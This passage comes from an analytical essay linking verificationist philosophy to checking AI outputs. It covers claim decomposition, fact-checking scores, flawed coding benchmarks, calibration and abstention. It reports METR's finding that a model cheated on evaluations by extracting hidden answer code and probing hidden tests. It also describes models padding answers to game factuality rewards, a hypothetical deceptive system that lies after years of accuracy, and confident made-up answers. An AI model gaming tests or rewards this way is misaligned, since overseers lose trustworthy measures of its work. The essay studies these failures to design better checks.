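The programmer can confirm that the function has a fault by finding one list it sorts incorrectly, but failing to find one doesn't confirm that there are no faults. The same asymmetry was a serious problem for conclusive verification as a test of meaning, because the test accepted "there is a white raven" but counted its denial as nonsense. A verifier that can confirm "there is a leak" but not "there is no leak" doesn't have this problem, since nobody concludes that the second sentence is nonsense.

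The asymmetry can still distort a reward. If the system earns a point for each claim the verifier confirms, it can earn points by reporting leaks that the verifier can reproduce, but not by correctly reporting that there are none. If it instead earns a point for each claim the verifier fails to refute, it gets a point for "no user data will ever leak" whenever leaks are hard to find.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls the underlying problem a "completeness blind spot". Here "completeness" means that a check has missed no case, not that a verifier accepts every properly supported claim. Suppose a model says that the solutions of *x*³ = *x* are 0 and 1. Putting each number into the equation confirms both, but doesn't reveal that −1 is missing. Once someone has found all three, we know there are no more, because a cubic equation has at most three solutions. Yin thinks a check can rule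 out missed cases only for claims that can be stated formally. For open questions about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, a check can at best confirm the answers a model has proposed.

### Splitting a report into single claims

A verifier that accepts or rejects the report as a whole may accept the claim about the outage because the tests pass. This is the attachment problem again, and it happens in practice. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined an automated fact checker's mistakes and found that when it treated a statement with several parts as a single claim, it tended to accept the whole statement on evidence for only part of it.

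The usual remedy is to split the text and check each claim separately, much as the last repair of Ayer's criterion required each component of a sentence to qualify independently. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the percentage of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

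*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors, SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, and checks the rest by searching the web. VeriScore extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable and compares each with ten search results.

Suppose the programmer's verifier finds support for the claims about the tests, the sorting and the outage. A FActScore-style score would be three out of five, or 60 per cent. VeriScore would presumably leave out "release should wait", because it is advice, and give three out of four, or 75 per cent. VeriScore's first step separates sentences somewhat as the Vienna Circle did, but leaving a sentence out only excludes it from the score.

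Splitting works for claims joined by "and", but not for those joined by "or". Someone who says that the disk was full or the network failed has not asserted that the disk was full. A verifier therefore has to accept "the tests pass or no user data will ever leak" if the tests pass. This does little harm if readers notice how little they can learn about leaks from the sentence.

### Claims out of context

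If holism about testing is right, a method that checks claims one by one should sometimes go wrong. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives an example. A language model wrote a paragraph about Dick Hanley that mixed facts about two men of that name, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. The paragraph had a FActScore of 100 per cent because Wikipedia supported every fact, although no single person fit the description.

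The programmer could have the same problem if the shop had two orders servers, one for customers and one for testing. The programmer might confirm from the logs that the disk on "the orders server" was full and that "the orders server" went down, but the two entries might be about different machines.

A claim can also keep its meaning but seem better supported than it is. *The Warrant Gap* calls evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim only because it leaves out other facts or conditions. For example, a log entry showing that the disk was full at two o'clock seems to support the report's explanation that a full disk caused the outage, until the programmer reads another entry showing that the outage began at one. A verifier that retrieved only the first entry would accept the explanation.

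Researchers have tried to preserve some of the context. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the facts they qualify, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits the claim, then compares the retrieved evidence with the full claim again. But the second method does not solve the problem of incomplete evidence.

Manual checks suggest that programs usually split text accurately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that one of 410 extracted claims misstated the original, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and correcting them changed the score by an average of 0.006 over the whole sample.

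A language model that splits a text into claims can also replace a claim with one based on its training data, so the verifier checks a statement that the text contradicts. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found this in only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of claims when the instructions were neutral, and traced the problem mainly to instructions that allowed the model to make corrections.

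These results suggest that the pieces match the original sentences. They don't solve the problem in the Dick Hanley paragraph, because a program can split it perfectly and every piece will still be true of one man or the other. To catch the mistake, a verifier must also check whether all the claims concern the same person.

Holism also implies that a failed test does not by itself show which assumption is wrong. The fault may be in the new sorting function, the test, or the machine's settings. The programmer can usually find it easily by running the same test on another machine or on the old version of the function.

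### The assumptions behind a check

The system could get its explanation of the outage accepted by choosing a convenient auxiliary premise, such as "if a full disk caused the outage, the log contains an entry for 14:02". The verifier finds an entry for 14:02 and counts the explanation as confirmed. But if the log has an entry for every minute, finding one for 14:02 is no evidence about the disk. The log entry plays the same role here as the apple in Hempel's argument about the absolute.

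Such premises, like the strange compound in Church's proof, are harder to dismiss as a logician's trick when a developer trains a model to satisfy a verifier, because the training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts contrived assumptions, long enough training may lead the model to use them.

Yin asks who supplies the condition that a verifier checks. In Yin's case studies, one verifier passed all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. A verifier can also miss a mistake in the final answer if it is given only the steps.

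Proof checkers have the same weakness. Yin describes a system called Safe, which uses the proof checker Lean to check each step of a language model's reasoning. A language model also writes the formal statements that Lean checks. Lean can establish that a proof of a statement is correct, but not that the statement matches the original step or that the reasoning covers every case.

The best protection is to settle the assumptions before the system writes its report, as Lutz's criterion of empirical significance also requires. The programmer or a colleague can write the tests and the definition of sorting, and prevent the system from changing them. Before she looks at the log, she can ask the engineers who run the server what a full disk would do to it. Then, even if the system is wrong about the outage, it can't choose assumptions that make its report pass.

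### Trust in the verifier

A rule that allows only checkable claims is an instruction, so it doesn't have to pass its own test, and the same is true of Carnap's proposal. But "this verifier rarely accepts false claims" is a factual claim, and the programmer needs a reason to believe it. The verifier's own approval isn't a reason, because a verifier that accepted everything would accept that claim too.

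Approval from a second language model may not help much. Yin argues that the standard behind a check must be independent of the system under test, meaning that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Another language model is a separate system, but it may have learned the same mistakes. The result of running a program is a better standard because it doesn't depend on either model's assessment.

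Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no finite chain of supervisors yields an unconditional guarantee, because any AI system capable of auditing a general AI system must itself be general and so needs a supervisor too. The argument applies to attempts to certify everything a system might do, but a verifier of single claims can be much simpler than the system that makes them. The verifier for greatest common divisors, for example, only has to do some arithmetic. A person can examine a program that small and prove it sound, so it needs no further supervisor.

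The chain of trust in a fact checker ends less neatly, with people's judgments about evidence. Two of the researchers in the study by Amatya and colleagues independently labelled the same 300 claims from VeriScore's output. They agreed on 78 per cent, and both thought that 24 were not claims at all. VeriScore's approval was much better evidence than its rejection. Where the two researchers agreed, it was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

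VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if it finds no support for it, even if the claim is true. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims in the longer answers fell by about 20 percentage points. A developer who checks against Wikipedia and treats "unsupported" as "false" would penalize a model for true claims that the article omits.

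### Too restrictive and too inclusive

Hempel found that requiring conclusive verification excludes some meaningful statements and admits some meaningless ones. A verifier of AI outputs can likewise reject good work and accept bad work, and there is evidence that software tests do both.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model has to fix a reported fault. The model doesn't see the tests, which check whether the fault is gone and whether everything else still works. OpenAI published the collection in 2024, after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

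OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws remained. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of all 500 problems in the collection. The overall percentage may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

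In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned, so anyone who fixed the fault with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

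Strict tests can also favour a model that has seen the answers. One problem required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly request. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later release of the software had such a parameter. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the wording for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

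The same benchmark is also too inclusive. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The solutions came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, and the estimate adjusts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejected ones failed to fix the fault. METR cautions that the models could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

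OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found similar problems in it. OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. In the shop, a test might require two orders with the same date to stay in their original sequence because the old function happened to leave them that way. A new function could then fail the test for swapping those two orders, even though it sorts every order by date.

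A result from June shows how much can depend on what counts as passing. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

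When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The higher figure includes work the model didn't do. The lower one depends on METR having caught the cheating, and it may underestimate the model, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR used other evidence, including different benchmarks, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

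Fact checkers that score claims one by one can be gamed with a simpler trick. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a model could get a perfect score for its biography of Joe Biden by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained one version of Mistral, an open language model, to write biographies full of obvious facts and another to repeat itself. They did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

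To stop this, they built a filter called CORE. It removes claims that follow from truisms such as "this person exists", and never keeps two claims if one entails the other. Among the remaining options, it favours the claims that would most surprise someone who knew only the truisms.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
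| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the CORE filter, GPT-2 scored far higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing ordinary biographies. The filter reversed their ranking, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it blocks every way of inflating a score.

Padding can raise a training reward too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with VeriScore and added a helpfulness check to discourage answers that were true but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found that the main part of the reward outweighed its measure of relevance. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them have support, the main part is *S*/(1 + *T*). The programmer's report, with three supported claims out of five, would score 3/6 = 0.5. If the system added ten true remarks about the history of the shop, this would rise to 13/16, or about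 0.81.

It is less clear that training makes models exploit this. When Amatya and colleagues used the reward to train a model, the relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography, down from 1.4 before training. On general factual questions, it removed 4.4, up from 4.0. Their training run was only a tenth as long as the original, so a longer one might have had a larger effect.

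The relevance filter that exposed the padding removed too many claims. Where the two human judges agreed, 99 per cent of the claims it kept were relevant, but so were 45 per cent of those it removed.

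## What a checkable-only rule leaves out, and the alternatives

Better tests would stop a verifier from rejecting some correct answers, but a strict checkable-only rule also removes claims that no available test covers. Suppose a county council asks an AI system about an old suspension bridge, and the council's verifier accepts only what the inspection records and the bridge's sensors establish. The system may report that the north tower leans by two centimetres, but the rule would remove many other things the council might want to hear.

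### Six kinds of excluded claim

All the examples in this table concern the bridge except the conjecture, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Christian Goldbach.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The bearings will fail before 2031 | Not now, but later |
| Causal explanation | Road salt caused the rust | At some expense, and short of proof |
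| Advice | Close the bridge to lorries | The facts behind it, but not the priorities |
| Moral judgement | It would be wrong to cut off the village | Perhaps not even in principle |
| Warning based on weak evidence | The clicking may mean that wires in the main cable are breaking | Yes, at some expense |
| Conjecture | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Not now, and perhaps never |

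A forecast can be checked once its date arrives, unless somebody acts on it first. If the council replaces the bearings in 2028, nobody will learn whether the old ones would have lasted. Causal explanations are also only partly checkable. A laboratory can find salt in the rust, and engineers can compare bridges on salted and unsalted roads, but nobody can observe how this bridge would have aged without salt.

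Advice combines facts with priorities. Engineers can estimate how much strain lorries put on the cable, but that doesn't settle whether a lower risk is worth a long detour. The moral judgement is even harder to check. Ayer thought such judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false, and philosophers who think some are true disagree about whether any observation could support them. A program could compare the judgement with the council's written policy, but the policy might be wrong.

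The warning is probably the worst loss. The warning is only that wires may be breaking, and the noise is already some evidence of that. Engineers could check by closing the bridge for a day and opening up the cable. But if a rule made the system wait for their result before giving the warning, the system couldn't give the council a reason to send them.

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. No such search can prove it, and nobody knows whether a proof exists. Mathematicians still find conjectures useful because they suggest what to work on.

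So only the moral judgement and the priorities behind the advice seem likely to be uncheckable in principle. In training, however, a claim that takes too much work to check can cause the same problem as one that nobody can check. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, imagine a user who asks what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. If looking for the study would take more work than the supervisor's limit allows, the supervisor sees the same plausible answer either way and has to give it the same reward. They prove that training on such rewards cannot teach the model to behave differently in the two cases. The proof assumes that the supervisor never exceeds the limit, so exceeding it to check even a few randomly chosen answers would provide some of the missing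 information.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows what a strict rule might sacrifice and what it might prevent. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 42 per cent came with a complete proof in the proof checker Lean's language.

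A rule that allowed only results with Lean proofs would therefore have held back about 216 of the 372, though perhaps not for long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The model took about 88 hours to develop a solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. But Lean proofs are harder to write in fields where nobody has yet put the basic definitions into Lean, so one prominent example is a poor guide to the rest.

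The benefit of waiting is clearer. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step, so the strict rule should have stopped all three. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

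Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the flaws in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference affects what the case shows about strictness. If OpenAI found the error in a day, it could have checked for it before publishing. But outsiders could have found it only because OpenAI had published the manuscripts.

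Lean proofs would not have removed the need for expert readers. According to Leech and colleagues, by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A typo can cause a mismatch. In one case discussed in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022), someone had typed *f* instead of *g* in the formal version of an algebra problem, which made the problem much easier. A researcher on the project agreed that the statement was wrong but pointed out that the proof of it was still valid.

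A computer check also can't show whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean certificate, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company made a worse mistake in 2025, when researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A strict rule would have prevented these mistakes only if OpenAI had applied it to its announcements as well as to the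 proofs.

### When strictness pays

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. A model can write manuscripts much faster than specialists can read them, so a strict checkable-only rule moves some of the checking back to the company that produced them.

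The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose a true claim is worth *b* to the person who receives it and a false one costs *c*. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, passing it on unchecked pays on average only when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

For a hospital system that calculates doses, a wrong dose might do 999 times as much harm as a quick correct answer does good. An unchecked dose would then be worth giving only if it were more than 99.9 per cent likely to be right. The task is also narrow enough that a program can check every answer, so a strict rule would exclude very little of value.

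Strictness also helps when the system is persuasive and might be trying to mislead people. The council could normally estimate *p* from how often the system had been right before. But a deceptive system could be accurate for years and then lie about something important. Even a warning could be part of the deception, since a false report of breaking wires could lead the council to close the only road to a site that somebody wanted to isolate. If the council cannot estimate *p* and a mistake would do serious harm, it has good reason to refuse unchecked claims.

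The same formula leads to the opposite conclusion about an honest system's warnings. If a true warning would prevent a collapse, and a false one would make the council spend a day on an inspection, *b* might be 10,000 times as large as *c*. The warning is then worth giving if its chance of being true is above about 0.01 per cent. A strict rule holds doses and warnings to the same standard, although they need very different ones.

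Checking can also depend on publication. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented a model's attempts at ten research problems, said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A rule that withholds unverified proofs from everyone also withholds them from the experts who could verify them. The company could send a proof privately to a few referees, but it may not know whom to ask. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI recommended publishing results promptly, together with the model, prompts and computing power used.

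### What nobody mentioned

Checking every sentence in a report cannot show what the report omits. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, applied this point to plans to have AI systems do such research. He imagined asking a system whether an analysis lacks a key idea. If the system names one, he can usually check that the idea is relevant and missing, but he can't check a reply that nothing is missing. A system trained to produce only verifiable insights might still miss important ones all the time.

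This is more general than the difficulty of checking that an equation has no further solutions, because nobody may know what form the missing idea would take. It also makes a strict rule risky in a way that does not show up in the system's accuracy figures. The system could correctly tell the council the tower's lean, the paint's age and the number of lorries per day, but leave out the clicking noise. The report would then be badly misleading despite its perfect accuracy score.

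OpenAI's mathematics is a real example. After the August release, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the company had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model fully solved 63 per cent of 372 of these, its success rate across all of them was about 6 per cent. Even if the August results were all correct, readers could not tell the success rate from them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

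The strict rule guarantees that a system will leave some things out, but dropping it would not solve the problem, since a system can also leave things out for other reasons. The council could at least allow the system to say that it has concerns it cannot verify. It could also pay a second system to look for omissions, because each omission becomes checkable once somebody names it. A long search that finds nothing makes it more likely that a report is complete but doesn't prove it, just as each new piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the law that all copper does.

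### Training on checkable tasks

A rule that limits rewards to checkable tasks still allows a model to give warnings and advice. The rule's effect on warnings and advice depends on how training on checkable tasks changes the model's other behaviour. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than twenty open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved at mathematics did not carry those gains over to other subjects.

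The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally did well on other tasks too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general abilities. This suggests that rewards for checkable answers did not cause the poor transfer.

Such rewards can still train models to guess when they should decline to answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, gave models mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. After ordinary reinforcement training, the rate at which models declined to answer could fall by more than 80 per cent. This would be expected if a correct answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, because a guess then never scores worse than declining. When a tenth of the training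 problems were unanswerable, the models regained much of their caution with little loss of accuracy, and also became more cautious about factual questions.

These experiments are weaker evidence about advice or moral judgement than they may seem, because they measure transfer from some tasks with known answers to others. Nobody has an answer key for whether the council should close its bridge, so a study of advice would have to rely on people or models to rate it, and raters can prefer a persuasive answer to a good one. Ananthula and Kumarappan's small models are a reason for concern, because only the part of their output that a program checked was reliable.

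### Labels and probabilities

A system could keep unchecked claims and label every claim with the kind of check it has passed. Yin proposes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on where the standard for the check comes from.

- At level 0, a language model supplies the standard, as when a system says that it has checked its own work.
- At level 1, the standard is a fixed rule taken from the text of the problem.
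- At level 2, it is an independent result, such as a measurement or the output of a program.
- At levels 3 and 4, a formal system can also prove that nothing is missing, for a single property or for a whole limited domain.
- Level 5 would do the same for every property without restriction, which Yin says is impossible.

Approval from a second language model leaves a claim at level 0. The council would see both the lean of the tower, labeled level 2, and the warning about the cable, labeled level 0. OpenAI could similarly have labeled each manuscript to show whether it had a Lean proof and whether a mathematician had compared the formal statement with the original problem. Readers could also label claims about how the model works, such as OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on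 major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

A label describes a check but doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true. One faulty sensor provides a level 2 check, even though an experienced engineer's opinion may be much better evidence. Yin's scheme is also only a proposal. It draws on a survey of 17 papers, 11 of which Yin judged from their abstracts, and it includes no test of whether labels help people make better decisions.

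The system could state a probability instead. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its claims turn out to be true, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true. Calibration isn't enough to make probabilities useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

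A scoring rule can reward both honesty and information. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system estimates a 70 per cent chance that the bearings will fail before 2031. If it reports that estimate, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting that failure is certain would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50 per cent would raise it to 0.25. The system therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate.

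This method helps with the problem of saying how much a piece of evidence supports a statement, which Carnap and Ayer never solved. A developer can do without a general account of support by counting how often earlier claims with the same probability turned out to be true. But somebody has to decide which earlier claims to count, a difficulty that Reichenbach's probabilities also had. The choice matters because a model might be well calibrated on questions about geography and badly calibrated on those about bridges. The method also works only for claims that somebody eventually finds out to be true or false, so it doesn't help with moral judgements.

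A model's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Mason and Anand tested four families of open models on questions that included invented syndromes and conference talks that never took place. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 28 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Stated confidence was highest when the models made up something plausible. Mason and Anand chose many of the questions to provoke made-up answers, so the result may exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions.

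### Abstaining and spending a checking budget

A system that abstains selectively answers only when it has enough reason to think it is right. Training can encourage this with negative marking, as some examinations do. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering has a positive expected score only when the system is more than 75 per cent sure.

Sedoc and colleagues compared their method, in which one model defends an answer against another's challenges, with a much simpler one. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graduate-level science question eight times and counted the answer as confident only if all eight responses agreed. They agreed on 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were correct. With the same model defending the answers, the basic form of the debate counted slightly more answers as confident, but a smaller share of them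 were correct. The debate used about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods caught different mistakes. A stricter form of the debate and the repeated answers both indicated confidence on 54 per cent of the questions, and 96.3 per cent of those answers were correct.

Abstention is least reliable on hard questions, where people need it most. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the strongest pair of models accepted 52 per cent of the answers, and 59 per cent of those were correct, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. The weakest pair accepted 31 per cent of the answers, and only 15.2 per cent of those were correct, compared with about 22 per cent of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the weak verifier challenged answers on subjects it could partly evaluate and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

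Some of the uncertain answers may be worth an expensive check. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, used two small language models as cheap verifiers, which cost a tenth and a fifth as much as the reliable check. For each answer, their method works as follows:

1. It chooses one of the cheap verifiers, favouring the one that has recently given the better combination of accuracy and cost.
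2. It combines the verifier's score with the proportion of the other answers to the same problem that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer if the result is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the result is below a lower one, and pays for the reliable check if the result falls in between.
4. It also pays to check a few of the answers it has accepted or rejected, and uses all the reliable checks to adjust the thresholds.

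Hajihashemi and Shen aimed to accept at most 20 per cent of the wrong answers and reject at most 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| Problems | Answers given the reliable check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from the MATH collection | 19.5% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 24.6% | 18.4% | 19.8% |
| Trivia | 16.5% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Algebra | 14.9% | 13.8% | 11.1% |

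The method met both targets on every set and cost 26 to 37 per cent as much as checking every answer reliably. An earlier method, which combined only one of the cheap verifiers with occasional reliable checks, accepted 26 to 84 per cent of the wrong answers. But on the MATH and trivia problems the "reliable" check was another language model, GPT-4o, so those figures measure how often the method disagreed with GPT-4o. A system that accepts almost a fifth of its wrong answers is also far from safe enough to calculate doses.

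Mason and Anand chose which answers to check by how widely the model had spread its probability over possible next words. When they could check only 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the answers, this was 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than choosing by features of the text. The measure was misleading for citations, because the models spread their probability less widely when they invented a citation than when they gave a real one.

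Carnap held that accepting a statement always involves a decision as well as observations. The two thresholds make that decision explicit, and somebody has to choose the error rates behind them. That choice should depend on the consequences of a mistake, which neither method takes into account. A 40 per cent chance that the system is wrong about the age of the paint, at a cost of £1,000, gives an expected loss of £400. A 5 per cent chance that it is wrong that the cable is sound, at a cost of £20 million, gives an expected loss of £1 million. The council should inspect the cable first, even though the system is less likely to be wrong about it.
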